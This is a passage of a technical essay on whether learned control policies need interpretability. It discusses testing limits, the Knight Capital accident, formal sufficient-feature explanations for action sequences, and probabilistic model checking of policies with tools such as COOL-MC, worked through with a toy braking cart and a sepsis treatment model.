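3. Testing alone cannot give people that ability.
4. Understanding the system's decisions can.

Even if all four are true, it follows only that understanding is one way to make a system fit for use. Deployment requires understanding only if no other way would work, and a mathematical proof of safety is an obvious alternative.

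### Whether learned policies have to be opaque

In their 2021 survey of open problems, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues call the policies of deep reinforcement learning "essentially impossible to understand or trust". They add that policies are harder to interpret than ordinary predictive models partly because the agent gathers its own data. At the time, they knew of no general method for producing readable deep policies that performed well.

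One objection is that opacity is a choice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models from the start. A model can be a "black box" because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret and uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences is about as accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, particularly for structured data, where every input has a natural meaning.

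Rudin's explanation for this is that a finite dataset usually fits many different models almost equally well. If this group of good models (the "Rashomon set") is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require firms to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

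The cart would fall under the stricter rule, since its inputs are two meaningful numbers and a five-line table controls it. A car that steers by camera is a harder case, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from predictions in criminal justice, medicine, energy and finance, where a model's actions don't affect the inputs it receives later. Rudin and colleagues say it is an open question when a readable policy can perform as well as an opaque one. Rudin's argument is a good reason to try a readable policy first, but it does not show that one will always be available.

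### Foreseeing, catching and accounting for failures

After Knight Capital's trading accident in 2012, Daniel Hawke, an enforcement official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that brokers must examine every component of their systems and ask what would happen if it malfunctioned and what safety nets would limit the harm (SEC, 2013). Rudin and her co-authors add that failures need to be explained afterwards. They write that even if self-driving cars were very reliable, it would be a problem if a vision system malfunction caused a crash and nobody could explain the malfunction.

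But people allow other people to drive even though nobody can read a driver's brain. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that humans have none of the forms of transparency that researchers want from models. People may also explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it.

Lipton's discussion of trust suggests the reply that it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model errs only where people also err, handing control to it does not make the expected outcome worse, but if it errs in cases that people find easy, human supervision may always be worth keeping. People can plan for drivers who are tired, drunk or distracted because they know these failures from experience, but they have much less experience of how neural policies fail.

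This reply supports caution, but the premise still allows a firm to use a system whose failures it can catch without understanding them. For example, a certified laser scanner can stop the cart by cutting its power, whatever caused the bad decision.

### How far testing can go

Suppose the cart gets a better brake and a neural policy, and completes n test runs without a collision. If the runs were independent and each had a probability p of collision, the chance of no collisions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Claiming with 95% confidence that the probability is below p requires this chance to be at most 5%, so n must be at least about 3/p. Three thousand clean runs would therefore support a claim of less than one collision per thousand runs, provided the test conditions matched those in the factory.

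The numbers are much larger for cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the same formula a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that it was no worse. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) considers the claim that a fleet is 20% better. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated that showing this would take 4.97 billion miles, over which about 43 people would die at the claimed rate. Bayesian methods, which take prior beliefs into account, also gave distances that the paper calls prohibitively high.

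A fleet of ten thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could drive that far in about ten years, but the public would be exposed to the risk all that time, and engineers would change the software. The old version's safety record might not apply to the new one because, as Marzari and colleagues stress, a policy shapes the situations it encounters.

Defenders of testing can combine mileage with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that operational evidence matters more for systems that use machine learning, because machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine operational evidence with evidence from design and verification. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, for instance 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering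 target. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the safety claim consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Firms can also deploy in stages, using the safe operation of a few vehicles to justify adding more.

These calculations still depend on what the test records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record the four failures but not their types. They find that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. Sorting the failures also takes judgement, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody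 has to work out what would have happened without braking.

Testing can therefore be enough where failures do little harm or modest reliability is acceptable, as in executing small trades. It provides much weaker evidence that deaths will be extremely rare, and engineers can't tell from a failure rate which situation will produce the next failure.

### Whether a proof could replace understanding

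Suppose a verifier proves that the cart's network always brakes at speed 2 when the obstacle is within five cells, and a model checker proves that the probability of a collision is below the factory's limit. The factory manager might then reasonably see no need to know why the network brakes. A shield can offer a similar guarantee for a policy that nobody understands.

The usual reply is that a proof covers only the specification and the model, and a person must judge both. If a wet floor raised the brake's failure rate from one in ten to three in ten, the probability of two failures in a row would rise from 0.01 to 0.09. The cart would be far more dangerous even though the proof contained no mistake. Marzari and colleagues make a related point about safety certificates borrowed from control theory, which can give strong guarantees over long runs but add their own modelling assumptions. Engineers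 must also verify any certificate they learn from data.

This reply is not enough to show that deployment requires interpretability. An engineer has to understand brakes and floors to judge whether a failure rate of one in ten is realistic, and she has to understand the factory to judge whether "never collide" is the right specification. She can make both judgments without knowing why the network chose to brake.

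Understanding the policy can still help her discover what the specification left out. Suppose the cart also had a camera, and an explanation showed that the network was braking in response to a yellow line painted near the obstacle. She would then know to check what happens when the line wears off, a case she might never have thought to specify. Explanation is therefore useful alongside proof, though this doesn't establish that every safe deployment needs an explanation.

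### What understanding adds, and which kind

Lipton recounts a medical case in which reading a model could have prevented harm. Caruana and colleagues described a model of pneumonia patients' risk of death that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Testing the model on more data from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy, but a doctor who could read the model might have noticed the problem.

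Rudin reports a similar benefit from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting those assumptions improved the predictions significantly.

She doubts that explanations added after training, by which she means surrogate models, can serve the same purpose. A surrogate that agreed with the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations to trust. A surrogate can also match the original's outputs while using different features. For example, a rule based on race may imitate a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both, but the rule would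 misdescribe how the model works.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates, but not to a proved claim about a single decision, such as that the distance and the speed together forced the network to brake. That claim can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the network. Her other complaint, that explanations leave out too much, does apply to it. She shows an image of a husky for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image mattered, but not how the network used them. Likewise, the proof about the cart identifies which inputs were enough to force braking, but not how the network used those inputs.

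Lipton raises a more basic difficulty with the term "interpretability", which covers several aims. People may want to trust a model, find causes in the world, know whether the model will work in new conditions, get useful information for their own decisions, or check that it is fair. Some of these aims don't require understanding the model. If trust only means confidence that the model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. Lipton wrote mainly about models that make predictions, but the point also applies to policies.

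This argument is meant to support Wang and colleagues' claim about barriers to deployment, but they use "interpretability" to mean at least three things: a guarantee that training converges on an optimal policy, transparency about how training gets there, and an interpretation of the resulting decisions. A guarantee of convergence could reassure an engineer who has to retrain the cart's policy, but it wouldn't explain why the cart brakes at five cells. The argument for interpretability fails if its advocates object to opaque decisions and then propose transparent training as the remedy.

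Lipton advises researchers to define interpretability before claiming that a model is interpretable. For explanations added after training, they should state an objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it, because an explanation can please people without being faithful. Lipton describes work by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. The explanations could sound plausible without describing the agent's decisions.

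### Knight Capital and the limits of readable code

Knight Capital's software was conventional code that its engineers could read. The SEC reconstructed the accident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg did this and counted the shares traded so that it could stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or software switch, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

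On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the flag set and ran Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. During the accident, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

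A defender of interpretability could fairly answer that the failure of Knight's system is no evidence against understanding, because Knight's staff did not understand it. But designers can only make a system readable, and somebody still has to read the right part at the right time. Knight meant to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code, yet nobody noticed before the market opened that the function was still on the eighth server, although the emails had named it. Several of the safeguards that the SEC criticised Knight for lacking also required little insight into the code. A second technician could have checked the installation, and an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders.

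Readability was most useful after the accident, when it let investigators trace the loss to a change made in 2005 and a server missed in 2012. If a neural policy had sent the orders, investigators could have replayed its decisions but might not have found a particular part that caused the loss.

### Three purposes for an explanation

At Knight, people could have used a better understanding of the system before the new code went live, while it was trading, and after the loss. These three times match the requirement that people foresee failures, catch them, or account for them. One can judge an explanation of a learned policy by how well it serves these three purposes.

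| Purpose | Who needs it, and how quickly | What it must help them do | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection before use | Engineers and assessors, over days or weeks | Find faults and missing specifications across many situations | Learn that braking begins at five cells and ask whether that is early enough on a wet floor |
| Oversight during operation | Operators, often within seconds | Decide whether to intervene | Tell a necessary stop from a mistaken one |
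| Account after a failure | Investigators, over weeks or months | Find what caused the action and what would have prevented it | Determine whether the policy, the sensor or the brake caused a collision |

An explanation that is useful for one purpose can be useless for another. A decision tree that agrees with the network in 99% of states could help an engineer find faults before deployment, as long as she checks them against the network. But after a collision, an investigator needs to know whether the tree agreed with the network in the state where the cart failed to brake.

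## Which inputs provably fixed a sequence of actions

With a verifier, an investigator can analyze a collision using the network itself instead of a surrogate. She fixes some of the recorded readings, lets the others vary, and has the verifier check whether the network could then output a different action. If the verifier returns UNSAT, no different action was possible, so the fixed readings were enough to determine the action. In 2023, Bassan and colleagues extended this method from single decisions to sequences, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so.

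### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Let N be the network, F the set of its input features, and v an input for which N chooses the action c. A sufficient feature set, which the literature also calls an abductive explanation, is a subset E of F with this property:

For every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = c.

A set of features E is sufficient if the features outside it can take any values without changing the action. To check a candidate E, one gives the verifier an input condition P, that the features in E have their values from v, and an output condition Q, that the action is not c. If the verifier returns UNSAT, no input satisfies both conditions, so E is sufficient.

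A contrastive feature set is a subset C whose alteration can change the action while all other features keep their values:

There is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and N(x) ≠ c.

Here the verifier has to return SAT, and the input it finds is an example of the change.

Suppose the cart also reports its battery charge b, which its policy ignores. The cart brakes when it is d = 4 cells from the obstacle and moving at speed v = 2. Holding d at 4 does not force it to brake, because at v = 1 it would keep its speed. Holding v at 2 does not force it to brake either, because at d = 6 it would also keep its speed. Holding both forces it to brake, so {d, v} is sufficient, while {d} and {v} are each contrastive. None of these sets needs to include b.

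The full set F is always sufficient but uninformative, so researchers look for smaller sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and receives 1 for all three. Inputs 1 and 2 together form a minimal set because neither is sufficient alone. But input 3 is sufficient by itself, so {3} is the minimum set.

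A greedy algorithm finds a minimal set using one query per feature. It starts with F, tries to free each feature in turn, and keeps a feature only if freeing it would let the action change. The set it finds can depend on the order in which it tries the features. In the toy network, freeing input 3 first gives {1, 2}, and freeing input 1 first gives {3}.

Sufficient and contrastive sets are dual. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. Every sufficient set is a hitting set for the contrastive sets. If it missed one, the action could be changed without touching any feature in the sufficient set, which contradicts sufficiency. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. In the toy network, the minimal contrastive sets are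 {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The minimal sets that hit both are {3} and {1, 2}, which are the two minimal sufficient sets.

The duality is useful because small changes to the input often change a network's output, so small contrastive sets tend to be easy to find. Once an algorithm has found them all, a standard optimisation solver can search for their smallest hitting set, which is the minimum explanation.

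### Adding the transition relation

An execution of k steps consists of states s₁, …, sₖ and the actions a₁, …, aₖ that the network chose in them. The transition relation T(s, a, s′) holds if action a can take the system from s to s′. A k-step sufficient set is a list E = (E₁, …, Eₖ), with one set of features for each step, such that:

For all x₁, …, xₖ: if T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, and xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on the features in Eᵢ for every i ≤ k, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i ≤ k.

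A k-step contrastive set C = (C₁, …, Cₖ) can change at least one of the actions:

There are x₁, …, xₖ such that T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, xᵢ agrees with sᵢ outside Cᵢ for every i ≤ k, and N(xᵢ) ≠ aᵢ for at least one i.

The size of such a set is the number of features in all its steps together.

If the cart's brakes never fail, the cart's braking at d = 4 and v = 2 always takes it to d = 3 and v = 1, where it keeps its speed. Explained separately, each step needs both d and v, which makes four features in total. The second step needs d because the cart would brake if d were 2, and v because it would brake if v were 2. Explained together, the steps need only d and v at the first step, because those values force the cart to brake and so determine the second state and action. The explanation is ({d, v}, ∅), with no features from the second step.

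This shorter explanation depends on T. With the original brake, which fails one time in ten, the cart could instead arrive at d = 2 and v = 2, where it would brake again. The explanation would then also need a feature from the second step, such as the speed. T records only which outcomes are possible, so a brake that failed once in a million times would have the same effect.

### Four algorithms

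The most direct method unrolls the network by joining k copies of N into one network with k times as many inputs and outputs, and adding the transition relation T as constraints between the copies. Any algorithm that explains single decisions can then explain the whole sequence. However, the time a verifier needs for each query can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Explaining each step alone, ignoring T, and combining the results takes much less computation. The combined set is sufficient, since each step's features force that step's action. It may not be minimal, even if every part is the minimum for its own step, as with the cart's four features.

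Incremental enumeration takes T into account without extra copies of the network. It starts by fixing every feature of every step, then tries to free the features of the first step one by one. Because the later states are still fixed, the later actions cannot change unless a₁ does, so the verifier only has to check a₁, which takes one copy of the network. When the search moves to the second step, it has already established that E₁ forces a₁. The query can therefore use T(x₁, a₁, x₂) with a₁ as a constant instead of computing N(x₁), and it needs the network only to compute the action for x₂. At step i, the query contains the earlier transitions with their actions filled in and a single copy of N.

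For the cart, this takes six queries. At the first step, the verifier returns UNSAT when the search frees b and SAT when it frees d or v, so the search keeps those two. Starting from d = 4 and v = 2, the action "brake" leaves only d = 3 and v = 1 possible at the second step, and the verifier returns UNSAT for all three features there.

The incremental search can return a redundant feature by Bassan and colleagues' own definition, although they argue that its result is always minimal. Suppose a machine halts whenever lamp A or lamp B is on, and lamp B can be on only if lamp A was on one step earlier. In a two-step execution, only A is on at the first step and only B at the second, so the machine halts both times. The search keeps A at the first step and B at the second. But B at the second step is enough, because it forces the second halt and implies that A was on at the first step, which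 forces the first halt. The search still keeps A because it finishes processing the first step before it starts on the second, so its answer is sufficient but larger than necessary.

To find minimum sets, the incremental method has to go through all the sufficient sets at every step, which quickly becomes too slow. Reverse enumeration uses the duality instead. It first finds the contrastive sets of each step alone, again with one copy of the network, and then works backwards to see whether earlier steps allow the change. There are three possible results:

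- The set is independent if the change is possible with all earlier features held. For example, when a robot turns, a new part of the room comes into view, and no earlier reading determines what is there.
- It is dependent if earlier features have to change too. At the cart's second step, d could be 2 only if d had been 3 at the first step.
- It is spurious if no earlier state could lead to it. Speed 2 at three cells would make the cart brake, but with reliable brakes no state leads there, because the policy brakes too early.

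The algorithm discards spurious sets and extends dependent ones backwards until they cover every step that must change. It then computes the smallest hitting set. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with k, but the search can stop early when a step depends only on the few steps before it.

### The experiments on GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues tested the algorithms on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid. Its eight inputs are its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and the readings of four obstacle sensors. The other task used the Turtlebot robot with its nine inputs. The networks had two hidden layers, each with 8 neurons for GridWorld and 32 for the Turtlebot.

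The researchers recorded 100 executions for each task, with 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 6 to 8 for the Turtlebot. They also used every prefix of each execution, which gave 931 GridWorld and 647 Turtlebot executions in total. Many of these overlap, so the samples are less varied than the totals suggest. The time limit was three hours per step. The table gives averages over the executions that each method solved in time.

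| Aim | Method | GridWorld: seconds | Features | Solved | Turtlebot: seconds | Features | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | Unrolling | 304 | 33 | 98% | 1,084 | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal set | Separate steps | 1 | 34 | 99.9% | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal set | Incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% | 764 | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum set | Unrolling | 405 | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 | 27.1% |
| Minimum set | Separate steps | 4 | 35 | 98.3% | 77 | 17 | 100% |
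| Minimum set | Incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% | 637 | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum set | Reverse | 39 | 7 | 99.7% | 267 | 5 | 96.8% |

On GridWorld, the incremental method found feature sets about half as large as those found by handling each step separately, in about the same time. For minimum sets, reverse enumeration was the only method that accounted for transitions and still solved nearly every execution. Incremental enumeration also averaged 7 features per set, but solved fewer than a fifth of the executions, probably the easier ones.

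The GridWorld result for unrolling is odd. Its minimal sets averaged 33 features, almost as many as when the steps were explained separately, and the largest had 112, which is every input of a 14-step execution. A minimal set could not be that large, because the target never moves, so once its coordinates are held at one step, holding them at the others is redundant. The comparison with separate steps is therefore more informative than the comparison with unrolling.

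One minimum set explained eight moves on the grid with 5 of the 64 inputs. Some of the starting location inputs and one sensor reading at the sixth step were enough to force the whole path, whatever the other sensor readings were. Explanations of single moves cannot show this, because each starts again from the current state.

Bassan and colleagues also compared reverse enumeration with two popular heuristic explainers. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features. For each execution, the researchers selected as many features with LIME and SHAP as reverse enumeration had used, and checked whether the selection included at least one feature from every contrastive set. For single steps, LIME's selection was sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of Turtlebot cases, and SHAP's was sufficient in 2% and 23%.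 For two to five steps, neither method's selections were sufficient in more than 2.1% of cases in either environment, and for six or more steps they never were.

The test is strict because it allows only the minimum number of features, so a single wrong choice means failure. A few extra features might have made some of the sets sufficient. LIME and SHAP are also designed to rank features by influence, not to find sufficient sets. Still, the results show that someone who reads the top features from LIME or SHAP as "the inputs that made the robot do this" would usually be wrong.

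### What the guarantee leaves open

Some of the values that the verifier tries for the free features may be impossible. The Turtlebot queries let each of the seven distance readings vary between 0.2 and 1 independently of the others at that step, although a real wall usually affects several neighbouring beams. A sufficient set remains valid when impossible inputs are included, but it may contain features that matter only in situations that never occur. For example, when the cart's second step was explained alone, v was needed only because of a state (three cells, speed 2) that no earlier state leads to. A contrastive set can be misleading, because the change it describes may be impossible. Errors in T are more dangerous, because if engineers assume that the brakes never fail when they sometimes do, the "sufficient" set may not be sufficient on the real cart.

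Researchers who work on classifiers have tried two remedies. One is to let the free features vary only slightly, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) does by defining sufficiency within a small region around the actual input. This excludes many absurd inputs, but calling a feature "irrelevant" then means only that small changes to it don't affect the classification. If a distance sensor failed and suddenly read zero, the guarantee would no longer apply.

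The other remedy is to train a network to output a small sufficient set along with each answer. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proposes this partly because the usual method depends heavily on inputs unlike the training data. Compared with sets computed after training, its sets were smaller, more faithful, or both, and the networks predicted about as accurately. But training encourages sufficiency without guaranteeing it, so each set would still need a separate proof.

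Equally valid explanations can also differ. For the cart with reliable brakes, v at the first step and d at the second also form a minimum set. At speed 2, the cart can reach a distance of three cells only by braking at four, so those two readings determine everything else that matters. An investigator given ({d, v}, ∅) might focus on the first distance reading, while one given ({v}, {d}) might focus on the second. In a dispute, a manufacturer could present whichever set left out the sensor it had built.

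A feature belongs to every sufficient set exactly when it is contrastive by itself, because otherwise all the other features together would be sufficient. For the cart, only the first speed reading has this property. A report could therefore list the features that every explanation must contain and describe the rest as alternatives.

Like feature attribution, a sufficient set gives no information about an action's purpose. Feature pruning relates inputs to outcomes more directly by disconnecting an input and recomputing the probability of an event such as a collision. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they understand a policy better when they see 7 features instead of 34.

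The proof depends on the verifier. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, so it can choose a different action from the one verified when an input is very close to the boundary between two actions. Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 verification competition tightened its rules for this reason, and they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network. SobolBox, one of the competing tools, can return UNSAT based on sampling and optimisation, without a proof, so an investigator who received that answer would not have a guaranteed explanation.

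### The size of the network

Verification is hard mainly because of the neurons that replace negative values with zero. Each is either on or off, and fixing all their states leaves a linear problem that is fairly easy to solve. A GridWorld network has 16 such neurons, giving at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. A Turtlebot network has 64, giving at most 2⁶⁴, and eight copies of it would have up to 2⁵¹². Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations, but this growth is why it matters so much that the incremental method needs only one copy.

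Verification is already NP-complete, and explanations require further computation. Finding a minimal set takes a number of queries proportional to the number of features, while finding a minimum set can take exponentially many. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Finding every unsafe input is harder still. Marzari and colleagues classify it as #P-hard, the level of problems that require counting all solutions. They report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision avoidance network. A probabilistic method covered about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

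The fastest verifiers save time by approximating. They calculate upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output and pass them through the network. If the bounds on the network's output exclude the unwanted action, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. In tests on networks for four control tasks, Marzari and colleagues found that such tools consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew.

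Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use such bounds to free many features at once. This takes care, because two features that are each irrelevant alone can matter together, like inputs 1 and 3 in the toy network. For every rival class i, the verifier gives an upper bound bᵢ on the rival's score minus the chosen class's score, which is negative while the chosen class is ahead. It also gives the most that each feature j could add to this difference, cᵢⱼ. All the features in a set A can vary together if

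bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival i, where the sum runs over the features j in A.

The method frees a large batch of features, tightens the bounds, and repeats. It does not require an order for the features to be chosen in advance. Because the bounds are approximate, the result may still contain unnecessary features, which an exact verifier can then remove.

On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the earlier method VERIX+ took 57 seconds on average and needed 160 of the 784 pixels. FAME followed by VERIX+ took 34 seconds and needed 114. The gains were less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On one of the two traffic-sign networks, the combined method was about six times as fast as VERIX+, but its sets were larger (333 features against 313). FAME also produced what Boumazouza and colleagues believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network.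 All these results concern single images, and the free pixels could change only slightly. A version for sequences of actions would also have to carry the bounds through T at every step, which usually loosens them.

Verifiers can now handle more than the small networks in these navigation tasks. The 2026 competition included a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters, an image network with 138 million, and two vision transformers, which are image networks built on the attention mechanism that language models use. The transformers had about 70,000 parameters each because their designers had kept them shallow and simplified part of their structure. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. Unrolling requires a query that covers several runs of the same network, which a new file format can express and the old one could not.

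These tools may not be able to explain every policy built from such networks. Marzari and colleagues tested fully connected networks with discrete actions, and they list policies with memory among the open problems. A recurrent policy carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Only some hidden states can result from a real history, and nobody has a practical way to describe exactly which ones. If a verifier let the hidden state vary freely, it would include states that no sequence of observations could produce. A sufficient set could then include features that matter only for those impossible states. Transformer policies are similarly difficult to verify, because they read histories of varying length and attention does not break down into the on-off cases that exact verifiers rely on.

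## Explaining a policy by model checking its possible futures

A sufficient set identifies the inputs that fixed a sequence of actions, but not where those actions were likely to lead. An engineer can compute the likely outcomes with model checking if she has a model with finitely many states and a probability for every transition. The size of the network matters much less than it does in network verification, because a program runs the network once in each state and records the action, without analyzing the neurons.

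### The cart's induced chain

A deterministic policy π induces a Markov chain in which the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is P(s, π(s), s′). *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to stochastic policies, as long as the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The chain needs only the states that the policy can reach from the start, since leaving out the others changes no probability. If the cart starts six cells from the obstacle at speed 2, there are 18 combinations of distance and speed, plus the collision, and the policy can reach eight of those combinations. Two of the eight are safe stops, and the table gives the collision probability for the other six.

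| State (d, v) | Action | What follows | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | brake | stop (0.9) or collision (0.1) | 0.1 |
| (2, 1) | brake | stop (0.9) or (1, 1) (0.1) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| (3, 1) | keep | (2, 1) | 0.01 |
| (2, 2) | brake | (1, 1) (0.9) or collision (0.1) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 |
| (4, 2) | brake | (3, 1) (0.9) or (2, 2) (0.1) | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028 |
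| (6, 2) | keep | (4, 2) | 0.028 |

The collision state has value 1, and any state from which no collision can follow has value 0. The value of any other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Each row uses only the rows above it, but in a chain with loops, a model checker solves the equations simultaneously.

The two terms in the sum 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 show where the risk comes from. If the first brake works, the cart crashes only when the next two attempts both fail, which adds 0.009 to the collision probability. If the first brake fails, the cart is two cells from the obstacle at speed 2 and crashes with probability 0.19, which adds 0.019. The first brake, at four cells, fails in only one run out of ten, but those runs account for about two thirds of the collisions.

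The same calculation gives 0.0199 for a cart that starts seven cells away, and 0.028 again for one that starts eight cells away. The extra cell makes the cart less safe because at speed 2 it jumps from six cells to four and skips five, where it could have braked. Few people would notice this in the policy's five-line table, although it contains everything needed to work it out.

The number 0.028 is not evidence of why a network with this policy would keep its speed at six cells, because any other network with the same actions in these states would produce the same chain. It is also not evidence of why a particular cart crashed. An investigator would need the log for that.

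### Questions in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a temporal logic for asking how likely a course of events is. In PCTL, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X φ means "φ holds at the next step", and F φ means "φ eventually holds". The formula φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₂ eventually holds and φ₁ holds until then. F≤k and U≤k add a deadline of k steps. The operator P compares the probability of such a formula with a threshold. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gives the example of asking whether the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe area within 10 steps is below 5%. Replacing the threshold with a question mark makes the formula a query for the probability itself.

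| Query | Meaning for the cart | Value from (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| P=?[F collided] | It ever collides | 0.028 |
| P=?[F≤3 collided] | It collides within three steps | 0.010 |
| P=?[¬(d = 2 ∧ v = 2) U collided] | It collides without first being two cells away at speed 2 | 0.009 |
| P=?[F≤4 v = 0] | It stops within four steps | 0.891 |
| Pmin=?[F collided] | It collides under the policy that is best at avoiding this | 0.002 |

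The last query concerns the full MDP instead of the chain. The policy achieves 0.002 by braking at every step. It usually stops the cart five cells short of the obstacle, so it would be useless if the cart had to deliver something near there.

When a policy violates a probabilistic requirement, the counterexample can be more than a single trace. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) defines it as a minimal part of the model that contains the violating behaviour. If the factory allowed a collision probability of at most 0.015, the branch where the first brake fails would be a counterexample by itself, since it contributes 0.019. An engineer could then focus on what the cart does before and after it reaches four cells.

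### How COOL-MC works

Dennis Gross and colleagues released COOL-MC in 2022 to apply these queries to neural policies. It relies on an existing model checker called Storm. An analysis has five steps:

1. Build the chain. From the initial state, the tool runs the network to get an action, adds every state to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state that matters to the query.
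2. Label the states. The user supplies rules, such as "danger" for a cart two cells away at speed 2. The tool can also label each state with the action the policy takes there.
3. Query the chain. Storm computes the probability of the PCTL formula.
4. Remove an input. The tool sets all the weights leading out of one input to zero, builds the chain again and repeats the query. The change in the probability measures how much the policy's safety depends on that input.
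5. Add importance labels. The tool shuffles one input's values among the states, leaves the other inputs alone, and checks where the action changes. Each state gets a label for the input whose shuffling changes its action most often.

The fourth step, feature pruning, comes from *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024), and the use of importance labels in queries comes from *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations* (Gross and Spieker, 2025). Ordinary importance scores rank inputs for the whole policy or for a single state. With the labels, a user can also ask about what happens over time, such as how likely a stock-ordering policy is to reach a Friday on which the day of the week is not its most important input.

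### Sepsis treatment

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) analysed a benchmark model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other researchers had built the model from about 17,000 intensive care patient records. It has 717 states, nearly all of which are clusters of similar patient conditions with 47 measurements each. The policy chooses among 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

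Gross first checked the full MDP to find the limits on what any policy could achieve. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best. The probability of severe organ dysfunction, meaning a severity score in the top quarter, is at least 0.4428 under any policy. These bounds are useful after a bad outcome because they separate harm that a policy could have prevented from harm that no choice of treatment in the model would have prevented.

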